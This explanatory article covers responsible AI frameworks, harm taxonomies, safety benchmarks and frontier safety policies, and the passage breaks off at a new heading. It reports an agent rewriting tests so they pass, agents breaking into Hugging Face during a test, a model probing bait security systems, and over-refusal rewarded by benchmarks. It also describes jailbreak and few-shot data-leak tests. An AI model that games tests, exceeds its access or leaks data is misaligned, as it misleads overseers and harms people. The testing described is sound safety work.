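# Which Misuse and Ethical Harms Responsible AI Frameworks Are Expected to Address

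## What responsible AI frameworks are

Governments, companies and researchers use the term "responsible AI" for work on preventing harm from artificial intelligence. Capability work, by contrast, aims to make systems do more or perform better. Suppose a hospital uses a program to decide which patients a doctor should see first. Raising the program's overall accuracy is capability work, while checking whether it misses serious illness more often in women than in men, and correcting it if it does, is responsible AI work. The two overlap because a program that makes fewer mistakes usually does less harm.

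Many definitions are wider than this. *A Matrix for Selecting Responsible AI Frameworks* (Narayanan and Schoeberl, 2023) applies the word "responsible" to systems that keep unwanted risks low and also bring benefits. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) uses the term as an umbrella for efforts to make AI safe, ethical and good for society. But requiring someone to provide benefits is harder than requiring them to avoid a named harm, and lawmakers and companies have mostly built their firm duties around harms.

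A responsible AI framework is a law, standard, code or company policy that sets out which harms from AI people or organisations must prevent, and how. Such frameworks usually stress fairness, privacy, security and human rights, according to *Who is Responsible?* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or code). These principles date from a time when most AI systems made predictions, such as whether a borrower would repay. They are harder to apply to generative systems, because nobody can list in advance everything a chatbot might write or every way people might want to use it.

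### Kinds of framework

Some frameworks are statements of principle that governments agree on without making them law. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, was the first AI standard that governments set jointly. Its five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency; safety and security; and accountability. Countries that adhere to the text make a political commitment to do their best to follow it. UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture body, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in November 2021. It is also voluntary, and all 193 member states backed it, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. Preventing harm is one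 of its stated aims. It also treats ethics as a basis on which a society may accept or reject an AI technology, which leaves room for deciding that nobody should build a particular system at all.

Management standards are more practical. They tell an organisation how to manage risk, but largely let it decide how much risk is acceptable. The best-known American example is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It divides the work into four functions: "govern" (assigning responsibility for AI risk), "map" (identifying what a system is for and whom it could hurt), "measure" (testing for those harms) and "manage" (deciding what to do about them). Following the framework is voluntary (OECD, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers similar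 topics, but outside auditors can check whether a company meets it and certify the company.

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, is binding law. It bans some uses of AI and sets strict requirements for others, such as hiring. Regulators can fine those who break it.

AI companies write two further kinds of document. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a company's models. OpenAI's, for instance, forbids scams. A frontier safety framework sets rules for the company itself on handling extreme risks from its most capable models. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities, such as being able to give someone real help in building a biological weapon.

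Governments and companies also make pledges together. In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of the largest US AI companies signed voluntary safety standards, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that six companies signed and that the standards cover internal controls, audits and board oversight.

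Texts without legal force can still matter, partly because later writers borrow from them. NIST took its definition of an "AI actor" from the OECD and adapted the OECD's definition of an AI system. People disagree about how much to leave to such texts. In *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*, Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025) point out that legislators drafted the EU AI Act before generative AI became prominent, and that laws are slow to change. They generally want the law to set broad aims and processes and leave specific technical problems to voluntary industry standards, though they accept that it should ban some uses. Four of the five worked at Google, which has an obvious interest in how much is left to voluntary standards.

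Officials can quickly update a voluntary framework for new technology, but they can also quickly drop a harm from it. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework, and NIST is now preparing a revised version.

### Four sources of harm

The harms in these documents come from four sources, and the remedies differ.

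Misuse occurs when someone deliberately uses AI to hurt another person. For example, a fraudster might clone a woman's voice with an AI tool and use it to ask her parents for money over the phone. Developers try to stop misuse by making models refuse certain requests and by closing accounts.

An AI system can treat people unfairly without anyone intending harm. For example, an employer's screening program might learn from ten years of hiring decisions in which men got most of the jobs, and then rank women's applications lower. Training the program to refuse harmful requests wouldn't help, because the employer is using it as its maker intended. Someone has to compare the results for men and women and then change the program or stop using it.

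A product can also harm its own user, as when a companion chatbot encourages a lonely teenager to stop eating. A model can also act against its instructions. For example, a programmer tells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to repair some software until it passes its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests instead of fixing the software. Keeping models under control is a separate research subject. It bears on misuse and ethical harm only where a framework ranks this source of harm against the other three, as when a company decides which dangers would justify holding back a model.

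Some cases do not fit neatly into one category. A person might ask a general chatbot how much of a medicine to take and follow the answer as if a doctor had given it. The person means no harm, and the developer never offered the chatbot as a substitute for a doctor. Lawyers call this reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside a system's intended purpose that its maker should expect from ordinary human behaviour. In 2024 the OECD countries revised their principles to call for safeguards against "uses outside of intended purpose, intentional misuse, or unintentional misuse". They also added that people must be able to override, repair or shut down a system that shows undesired behaviour. With the existing language on discrimination and safety, the principles now touch on all four sources of harm. They do not specify how much protection is enough, since the safeguards need only be "appropriate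 to the context".

### Developers, deployers, users and the people affected

Preventing a harm also requires deciding who is responsible for preventing it. In the hiring example, the software firm that built the screening program is the developer (called the "provider" in EU law). The employer that puts it into use is the deployer. The recruiter who reads the rankings is the user, and the applicant is the affected person, who may never learn that a program was involved.

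One party can hold several of these roles. A bank that builds its own credit model is both developer and deployer, and a teenager talking to a companion chatbot is both user and affected person. In the voice-cloning fraud, the user is the fraudster and the affected people are the parents who get the call. The parents never agreed to the voice-cloning tool's terms of service.

The division matters because developers and deployers know different things about an AI system. Allison-Hope and colleagues observe that the developer knows more about the system's training and workings, while a company that deploys it, such as a financial firm, knows more about its inputs and outputs. A developer may not know that an employer uses its program to fill warehouse jobs in one town, and the employer may not know what data shaped the program's rankings, so either could miss a problem that someone with both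 facts would see.

Frameworks differ on who is responsible for an AI system. The OECD places its main duties on "AI actors", those who play an active part in a system's life, including whoever deploys or operates it. People who are only affected by the system are "stakeholders", and AI actors should give those it harms enough information to challenge a result. UNESCO counts end-users as AI actors, so its guidance on ethical conduct also applies to a recruiter who uses an AI tool or a customer who uses a chatbot.

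Many frameworks are vaguer than either. Narayanan and Schoeberl reviewed about 40 that set out practical steps for organisations, and found that many did not say who should carry out the steps, while others addressed groups as broad as "AI practitioners". In a company with separate engineering, legal and management teams, each team can then assume that the task belongs to another.

### Two research traditions

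The ideas in these frameworks come largely from researchers in AI ethics and AI safety. Ethics researchers mostly study systems already in use and their effects on people, including biased decisions, facial recognition, and the lack of any appeal for people rejected by an automated system. Safety researchers tend to start from what models can do, or may soon be able to do. They study catastrophic risks, attacks on models, and ways of monitoring a model's inner workings. AI ethics has had more influence on discrimination rules, and AI safety on frontier safety frameworks. The two groups compete for funding and public attention, and some ethics researchers argue that talk of future catastrophe distracts from harm AI is causing now.

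To measure how much AI ethics and AI safety researchers engage with each other, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh gathered 3,555 papers, up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers came from that field's two main conferences. Because AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, then gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions. A paper gets 1 if it never mentions the other field, 2 if it cites it in passing, 3 if it discusses it in substance, and 4 if the other field is its central topic. The integration score measures how far a paper combines the concerns of both fields, from 1 for work that stays inside its own field or treats the other only as an opponent, to 4 for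 a method or proposal that serves both. Counting 3 and 4 as high on each score sorts the papers into four groups. The totals leave out 19 papers whose full text was not online.

| Group | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

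Most ethics and safety papers (95.4%) disengaged from the other field, and fewer than 2% built bridges to it. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field (1.48% versus 0.34%), while safety papers were more likely to build bridges (2.14% versus 1.19%).

It is easy to read too much into the 95.4% figure. A passing citation counts as low engagement, so the disengaged group includes about a fifth of the ethics papers and a third of the safety papers that cite the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scores don't measure intent. A paper on how hidden triggers in training data corrupt an image classifier has little reason to discuss hiring, yet it gets the same score as a paper where the omission is deliberate.

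To check how well the language model judged papers, the two researchers scored 272 themselves: all 172 that the model had first placed in the three small groups, and 100 random ones from the disengaged group. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was mediocre at first, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. The researchers then read the model's reasons wherever scores differed and changed their own scores where the reasons persuaded them, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. The later figures probably overstate how well the model judges papers, since the researchers were no longer independent judges once they had read its reasons.

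The counts for the small groups are the least reliable part of the result. If the model misclassified 2% of the disengaged papers, that would be about 67 papers, more than the whole bridging group. The researchers also left out "sociotechnical AI safety", a newer line of work that brings social science into the safety field and is a likely place to find bridging papers. The papers they did include may not reflect debates on internet forums. Errors of this size could greatly change the count of bridging papers without changing the finding that most papers stay within their own field.

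Yet the fields work on many of the same problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identified shared concerns from titles and abstracts, including systems that nobody can explain, vague requirements, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, secrecy about data, and failure when conditions change. Malicious use is a growing concern in both fields, and ethics conferences now publish work on jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. One researcher sorted the papers, without an independent check. The fields often approach the same problem differently. For models that anyone can download, ethics researchers mostly ask who is accountable for the results, while safety researchers ask what a malicious user could do.

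This separation can do damage when a remedy for one harm causes another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite Weidinger and colleagues, who noted that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models had biased the models against marginalised groups. A developer that tests only for toxic output would record the change as an improvement.

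## How possible harms are listed and tested

Developers mostly test for harms that someone has already written down. They work from a risk taxonomy, an organized list of possible harms used to plan tests, policies and reports. If a harm is missing from the list a company uses, its staff may never measure it. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) cites a count of at least 74 such lists. They differ widely, mainly because their makers started from different material.

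### Where the lists come from

Some lists of harms are based on past incidents. The AI Incident Database gathers reports from news, industry and academic sources. The OECD runs a monitor that uses language models to find incidents in international news. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitor holds more than 17,000 incidents. Real cases are good evidence that a harm can happen, but these records miss harms that nobody notices. For example, a job applicant unfairly rejected by a screening program will rarely know enough to report it.

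Even the published totals for a single database differ. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) put the AI Incident Database at over 3,000 cases, while Rowe and colleagues put it at just over 1,600 reports two years later. The database files several news reports under one incident, so the larger figure is probably a count of news reports and the smaller one a count of incidents.

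Other lists rest on expert judgement. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), which also goes by the number AI 600-1, is a companion to the 2023 framework and deals with generative AI. NIST wrote it under an order from President Biden, with help from a public working group and written comments. It lists twelve risks:

1. Easier access to information or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
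2. Confabulation, meaning false content that a model states with confidence.
3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content, including encouragement to self-harm.
4. Leaks or unauthorised use of personal data.
5. Environmental impacts, mostly from the computing power that models need.
6. Harmful bias, and "homogenization", where outputs become too alike.
7. Human-AI configuration, which covers relying too much on a system or becoming emotionally entangled with it.
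8. Information integrity, including large disinformation campaigns.
9. Information security, both attacks that AI makes easier and attacks on AI systems.
10. Copying of protected work, and exposure of trade secrets.
11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content, including child sexual abuse material and sexual images of adults who did not consent.
12. Value chain problems, such as data or components from suppliers that nobody can trace.

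NIST admitted only risks that already had some evidence behind them and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. That keeps the list grounded, but it also makes it age quickly. In 2024 NIST reported research finding that language models gave people planning a biological attack little help beyond what a search engine offers, and it tied that finding to the models of the time. By November 2026 the agency was asking for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability that AI gives a person. ("SI" is the US government's new abbreviation for AI.)

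A third approach is to combine existing lists. Slattery and colleagues, a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), searched academic databases, asked experts and followed up references. They found 43 documents that classified AI risks and extracted 777 risks from them. They had wanted a single classification but made two because the entries were too different in kind. For example, "diffusion of responsibility" describes why something goes wrong, whereas "noisy training data" names a specific fault.

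One taxonomy sorts risks by whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether anyone intended it, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Another sorts them into seven domains, such as privacy and security, with 23 subdomains. If a hiring program ranks women lower because it learned from past decisions, the harm belongs to the discrimination domain, but its cause is harder to classify because one writer might blame the program and another the employer who chose the data.

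Slattery and colleagues recorded each cause as the original document presented it. Their finding that 51% of the risks came from AI systems and 34% from humans therefore describes how people write about AI risk rather than who causes the harm. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 71% of the documents, misinformation in 44% and the welfare of AI systems in 2%, but a harm that few documents discuss may still be common. On average, the documents covered seven of the 23 subdomains, and the broadest covered 16. The repository has since grown to more than 1,700 risks and has gained a 24th subdomain, for risks from several AI systems interacting.

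AIR 2024, by Zeng and colleagues, lists risks drawn from 16 company policies and eight government policies from the EU, the US and China. Its four levels run from 4 broad classes, through 16 and then 45 narrower categories, to 314 specific risk types. Companies write usage policies to control their customers, so a list drawn from them covers misuse more fully than what the companies themselves do.

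MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, wrote its hazard list for AILuminate, a chatbot test. The first full version, from December 2024, has 12 hazards: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate, privacy, defamation, intellectual property, sexual content, and specialised advice (such as medical or legal). Each test item is a single prompt and reply, so the test can't measure harms that build up over months or across a whole workforce.

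### Four lists compared

The table compares the four lists on ten harms. The entries for AIR 2024 go by the 45 categories at its third level.

| Harm | NIST profile | MIT repository | AIR 2024 | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Child sexual abuse material | Yes | Yes, under toxic content | Yes | Yes |
| Leaks of personal data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
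| Fraud and scams | Partly (phishing) | Yes | Yes | Yes, under non-violent crimes |
| Unfair treatment of a group | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hateful text only |
| False answers stated with confidence | Yes | Yes | Partly (misinformation) | Partly (defamation, specialised advice) |
| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Environmental damage | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Job losses | Mentioned, not listed | Yes | Partly (harm to workers) | No |
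| A model pursuing its own goals | No | Yes | Partly (unsafe autonomous operation) | No |

The lists agree on grave crimes and on privacy. They differ on harms that don't involve a criminal, such as a user's dependence on a chatbot. The MIT repository, which was compiled from other lists, has an entry for each of the ten harms but includes no tests. MLCommons can grade a chatbot, but it leaves out four of the harms and covers three others only in part.

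A "yes" on a checklist can also cover only part of a risk. NIST suggests that organisations could group its twelve risks into malfunctions, misuse and harm to society at large, and it puts data privacy in all three groups. A company might train its model not to reveal personal details and mark privacy as addressed, even though a customer could still use the model to work out where a former partner lives.

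### A list drawn from complaints

The four lists draw mostly on experts and officials, but Rowe and colleagues started with ordinary users. They collected 5.7 million posts written on 1,000 Reddit forums between January 2025 and June 2026. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a Google language model, classified 575,000 of them as being about harm from AI. The researchers left out the comments beneath the posts because their data included only some of them.

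The model then summarised each post and extracted short concepts from it, such as "API token leaks". It merged these in batches of 200 until about 43,000 remained. The researchers then gave it the 20,000 most common concepts in a single prompt and told it to arrange them in two levels, without showing it any existing taxonomy at this stage. The resulting taxonomy has 12 categories and 47 subcategories. They spent about $3,500 on computing for the whole process.

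To check the filter, two researchers read 50 posts that the model had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. Of the accepted posts, 70% were about harm from AI. The researchers also report that the filter found 97% of the relevant posts, but this looks too high because rejected posts made up only half of their sample, compared with about nine in ten of the full set. The sample figures imply that one of the 50 rejected posts was relevant. At that rate, the model would have missed about 100,000 relevant posts in the full set and found closer to 80% of all relevant posts. Neither estimate is firm, because both rest on a single error in 50 posts.

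Rowe and colleagues then compared their categories with the 24 MIT subdomains. They judged that theirs covered 13, partly covered 8 and missed 3.

- **Covered:** both subdomains on privacy and security, both on misinformation, all three on discrimination and toxicity, disinformation and surveillance, fraud, overreliance, inequality and worse jobs, the devaluing of human work, and unreliable systems.
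- **Partly covered:** cyberattacks and weapons (the Reddit list has cyberattacks but no weapons), loss of human control over decisions, competition between developers, governance failure, models pursuing their own goals, dangerous capabilities, lack of transparency, and risks from several AI systems interacting.
- **Missed:** concentration of power, environmental harm, and AI welfare and rights.

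Some of these matches are loose. MIT's "exposure to toxic content" subdomain includes hate speech and extremism. The Reddit list has no category for hate speech, but the researchers counted the subdomain as covered because the list has entries on self-harm, deepfakes, misleading content and recommendation systems.

The missed topics came up on Reddit, but too rarely to form a category. More than 70% of the posts were about harm to the person writing, and it is hard to trace a higher electricity bill or a change in the balance of power to a particular chatbot. Complaints are more useful for finding harms that experts overlook. Unlike the MIT list, the Reddit list has separate entries for delivery drivers whose pay depends on an opaque algorithm, workers whose managers impose AI tools that don't yet do the job, and people grieving after a company withdrew a chatbot they were attached to.

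How often a harm appears in the Reddit posts is a poor guide to its importance. The most common category, at 45% of posts, was user frustration, and much of that was routine grumbling about the product. Reddit's users are younger, better educated, and more often male and American than the general population. All five researchers did the work at Google, and some of the complaints involve Google's products. They say they concentrated on harms that better design could fix. Rowe and colleagues recommend using the list alongside expert lists to spot new problems early, which seems reasonable.

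### Changing a list by political order

A government can also change a list without any new evidence about harm. The White House gave NIST its instruction about misinformation, climate change and diversity in the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. It presented the change as a way to protect free speech, and people disagree about what counts as misinformation. But NIST had chosen its twelve risks based on evidence, which the White House did not dispute in the plan.

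The instruction names the 2023 framework but not its generative AI companion. If NIST applied it to both, two of the companion's twelve risks, information integrity and environmental impacts, would be obvious candidates for removal or rewriting. The effect on harmful bias is less clear, because a tester can report that a program makes more mistakes for one group than for another without using the words diversity, equity or inclusion. The 2023 framework also treats fairness, with harmful biases managed, as a feature of trustworthy AI, and NIST could keep that feature after deleting the three words.

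NIST has been slow to carry out the instruction. Its March slides still listed the revision as one of the agency's tasks (NIST, 2026), and by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the plan, the agency had not published the revised version. The old text remains available, and companies can still use it.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", though Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that legal definitions stay as they are for now. NIST retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence* within a day, but the page still uses the old name for the AI Risk Management Framework. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that other agencies have also been inconsistent.

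Meanwhile, in addition to the draft on uplift, NIST published a report in November 2026 on a workshop with more than 400 participants about handling AI incidents. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers cyberattacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. Misuse and malfunction therefore remain on the agency's agenda, whatever happens to misinformation and climate.

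The outcome also matters outside government. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, reports that 33% of surveyed organisations named the NIST framework as an influence on their responsible AI work. Regulators elsewhere keep their own lists, including the systemic risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, so a company that sells in several countries may have to test for a harm that the US government has dropped.

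### From a category to a score

A tester can't work out from a category such as "privacy" alone what to type or how bad a result is. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for the auditing company Eticas, think working this out is the hard part of an audit. They go through the steps for one harm, leaks of personal data, from the category to a grade.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues start with the ways a leak can happen. A model may memorise someone's details during training and repeat them later. Or someone may enter the details while using the model, and the model may then reveal them to another person. They call this second case disclosure, and it needs its own test because the data reaches the model by a different route.

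To test whether a model discloses personal information, a tester puts a person's email address in the model's input and then tries to get the model to reveal it. The score is the share of attempts in which the address appears in the answer. The tester repeats this with zero, one and three examples of the model revealing an address. The examples simulate an attacker coaxing the model.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues took their results from DecodingTrust, a public benchmark that tested a March 2023 GPT-4 model. That model is long out of date, but the same arithmetic applies to newer models.

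| Condition | Attempts that leaked the address | Severity (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 0% | 1 |
| One example | 51% | 4 |
| Three examples | 84% | 5 |

The worst result determines the grade, so a severity of 5 gives an E, the lowest grade. The auditors also mark the problem as "systemic" because two of the three tests reached a severity of 3 or more.

The model leaked nothing until someone showed it how, and then it leaked a great deal. The average of the three rates, 45%, would obscure this difference, so the auditors use the worst result. The drawback is that adding a harsher test can lower a grade but never raise it, so two grades are comparable only if the auditors ran the same tests.

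Turning a rate into a severity also takes judgement. Disclosure reaches severity 5 at a rate of 60%, but memorisation reaches it at 30%. The auditors are stricter about memorisation because the person whose details leak may not know the model had them, whereas with disclosure a user typed them in. A 51% leak rate scores 4 for disclosure but would score 5 for memorisation. Others could reasonably choose different limits, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues call theirs a first attempt. They published the limits for this example but keep most of the others private as part of their business, so outsiders can't check how Eticas reaches most of its grades.

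Larger benchmarks test many categories at once. AIR-Bench, the test set that goes with AIR 2024, has 5,694 prompts for 314 risk types, or about 18 for each. That is enough to find a model that readily helps with some kind of fraud, but not enough to tell two fairly careful models apart on a single risk type. MLCommons uses far more prompts for its 12 hazards and sets most of its grades by comparison with a group of reference models. A grade of "Good" means the system gave roughly as many unsafe answers as the reference models did, so a buyer can't learn from the grade alone how often the system fails.

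Stanford HAI reports that MLCommons rated several leading models "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use. Every model tested did worse when testers used jailbreaks. The old GPT-4 model had also done worse under jailbreaks in tests involving email addresses.

### Which results developers publish

Developers publish far fewer results from responsible AI tests than from capability tests. According to Stanford HAI, almost all leading developers report scores on capability benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of exam questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software, but reporting on responsible AI benchmarks "remains sparse". AI News reports that most entries in the Stanford index's table of these benchmarks are empty. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two of them, and GPT-5.2 was the only one with a result on StrongREJECT, which measures how much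 harmful help a model gives when someone tries to jailbreak it. Most of the models had no results on fairness, security or human agency.

An empty entry doesn't prove that a company skipped the test, because developers run many safety tests of their own design and describe some of them in the documents they publish with a new model. But a company that designs its own test also chooses what counts as a pass, so outsiders can't compare results across companies. Buyers often can't compare two models on discrimination, even though they can compare them on software repair.

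The same chapter reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. Some of the increase must come from wider use of AI and more press attention. Nobody has a reliable count of uses, so the figures can't show whether AI systems have become more dangerous per use.

### Harm that depends on context

Scoring a category of harm relies on testers being able to recognise a harmful answer by reading it. They can do this for child sexual abuse material, but whether much other content is harmful depends on who is asking and why. The same explanation of which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed can protect a cleaner or help a poisoner. A benchmark that marks this explanation as unsafe gives models a better score for refusing to answer the cleaner.

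Small changes in wording can also affect results. Stanford HAI describes a test of how models handle false beliefs. The models did well when the prompt presented a false statement as another person's belief. When it presented the same statement as the user's own belief, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Someone with a mistaken belief about a medicine is the person who most needs the correction, and a single accuracy score from neutral questions would not have revealed the problem. Several leading models also lost close to half their accuracy on a Slovenian test of common sense when the questions were in a regional dialect.

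Raising one score can also lower another. Stanford HAI cites recent studies in which training that improved one aspect of responsible AI, such as safety, consistently worsened others, such as fairness or privacy. A developer that publishes only the score that improved misleads its customers, even if that score is accurate.

To judge whether unfair treatment is a harm, people first have to agree on what would have happened otherwise. NIST points out that calling something a harm assumes the AI system has made things worse than some baseline, and that people disagree about the right baseline when a system works better for one group than for another. Suppose a medical chatbot gives good answers in English and mediocre ones in Somali. Somali speakers may be better off than they were without the chatbot but further behind English speakers. NIST avoids the dispute by choosing examples in which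 the person would have done better with no AI system at all. Choosing among fairness measures raises the same problem.

Some harm appears only when many organisations use the same system, a situation NIST calls an "algorithmic monoculture". An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer's screening program can try the next employer, but if every employer in the area has bought the same program, it will probably reject them every time. An audit at any one of those employers would find only a single mistake.

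## How AI companies choose the extreme risks they must prevent

Developers deal with most of the harms on these lists through usage policies, training and ordinary product testing, and never hold back a model because of them. Frontier safety frameworks cover only a few extreme risks, for which companies often promise to delay or withhold a model if its safeguards fall short.

Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frontier AI safety frameworks in late 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published theirs by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea.

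### The four-part test

The fullest account of how companies select these risks is the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It considers these frameworks most useful for risks that share four features:

1. Heightened marginal risk: the model adds danger beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, already make possible.
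2. Severity and scale: the harm could be severe for many people or cost tens of billions of dollars.
3. Credibility: there is a plausible route from the model to the harm, even if the harm is unlikely.
4. Speed or irreversibility: the harm could happen almost at once, or nobody could undo it.

A model that could coach a beginner through making a contagious virus has all four features. A hiring program that ranks women lower also has a credible route to harm and may affect thousands of people, but the employer can switch it off and reconsider the applicants. The test identifies harms for which a company can't safely wait to learn from the first accident. It does not rank harms by importance.

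The test leaves a lot to judgement. Developers have no record of AI catastrophes, so they have to assess credibility on limited evidence, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. OpenAI and Meta publish similar criteria, which also require a risk to be measurable. This requirement is practical because a company can't set a threshold for something it can't measure, but it can exclude a harm simply because nobody has developed a good way to measure it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that neither company explains which criteria its excluded risks fail to meet.

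### From a threat to a release decision

Once a company suspects that a risk passes the test, it has to work out how the harm would happen. It does this through threat modelling, a method from cybersecurity and national security. Analysts can start with a disaster, such as the release of a biological weapon, and ask how an AI model might help someone cause it. They can also start with something the model does well and ask how someone could abuse it. They consult specialists, run tabletop exercises and study the history of comparable technologies. In a good threat model, they identify the attacker, the steps that person can't manage today, and the capabilities an AI model would need to get them past those steps.

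One outcome Meta's framework aims to prevent is the spread of known chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In one scenario, a small group of such people manages to carry out complex laboratory procedures reliably. Testers can check for this risk by seeing whether the model can talk a beginner through a comparable but harmless procedure. Stelling and colleagues found that only Meta and xAI publish scenarios or causal pathways this specific.

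The company uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards or stop. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI may not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the "Critical" threshold creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development.

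A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it can meaningfully help a "novice" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create a known threat. Anthropic's 2025 policy drew a similar line at significant help to people with roughly an undergraduate science degree. Microsoft's four-level scale starts earlier, rating a model "medium" if it gives some help to someone with a doctorate. These choices matter because a model can be very useful to an expert long before it can get a beginner through a whole project.

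Tests also don't always show whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. OpenAI explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document about its legal obligations, that a low score on certain tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has it. A high score leads to slower work, such as attacks by human experts and outside evaluations. OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out.

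After adding safeguards, a company has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how OpenAI makes this decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

### A worked example: GPT-6 Astra

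OpenAI applied these steps to its GPT-6 Astra model in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, and that it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules.

A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

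OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had Astra target a hardened browser, and it built an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the threshold.

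OpenAI's threat model had two routes to serious harm. A criminal could use Astra for an attack, or Astra could attack something without anyone asking it to. The second kind of attack had already happened earlier that summer, when agents running on another unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

OpenAI tested safeguards against both. On a set of jailbreak attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave the models the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face break-in and left the surrounding security systems as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to get into those systems in 56% of runs where it was told to develop attacks, while Astra never tried to.

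OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, initially opening its most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The release came less than four weeks after the first warning. Reaching the highest danger level therefore delayed Astra's release without preventing it, which is how the framework is meant to work. The weak point is OpenAI's final judgement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI attached no number to that phrase, and it chose both the tests and the passing standard. About one in twelve of the jailbreak requests still got past the model's own refusals, leaving other filters and monitoring to catch them.

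### Fixed and marginal baselines

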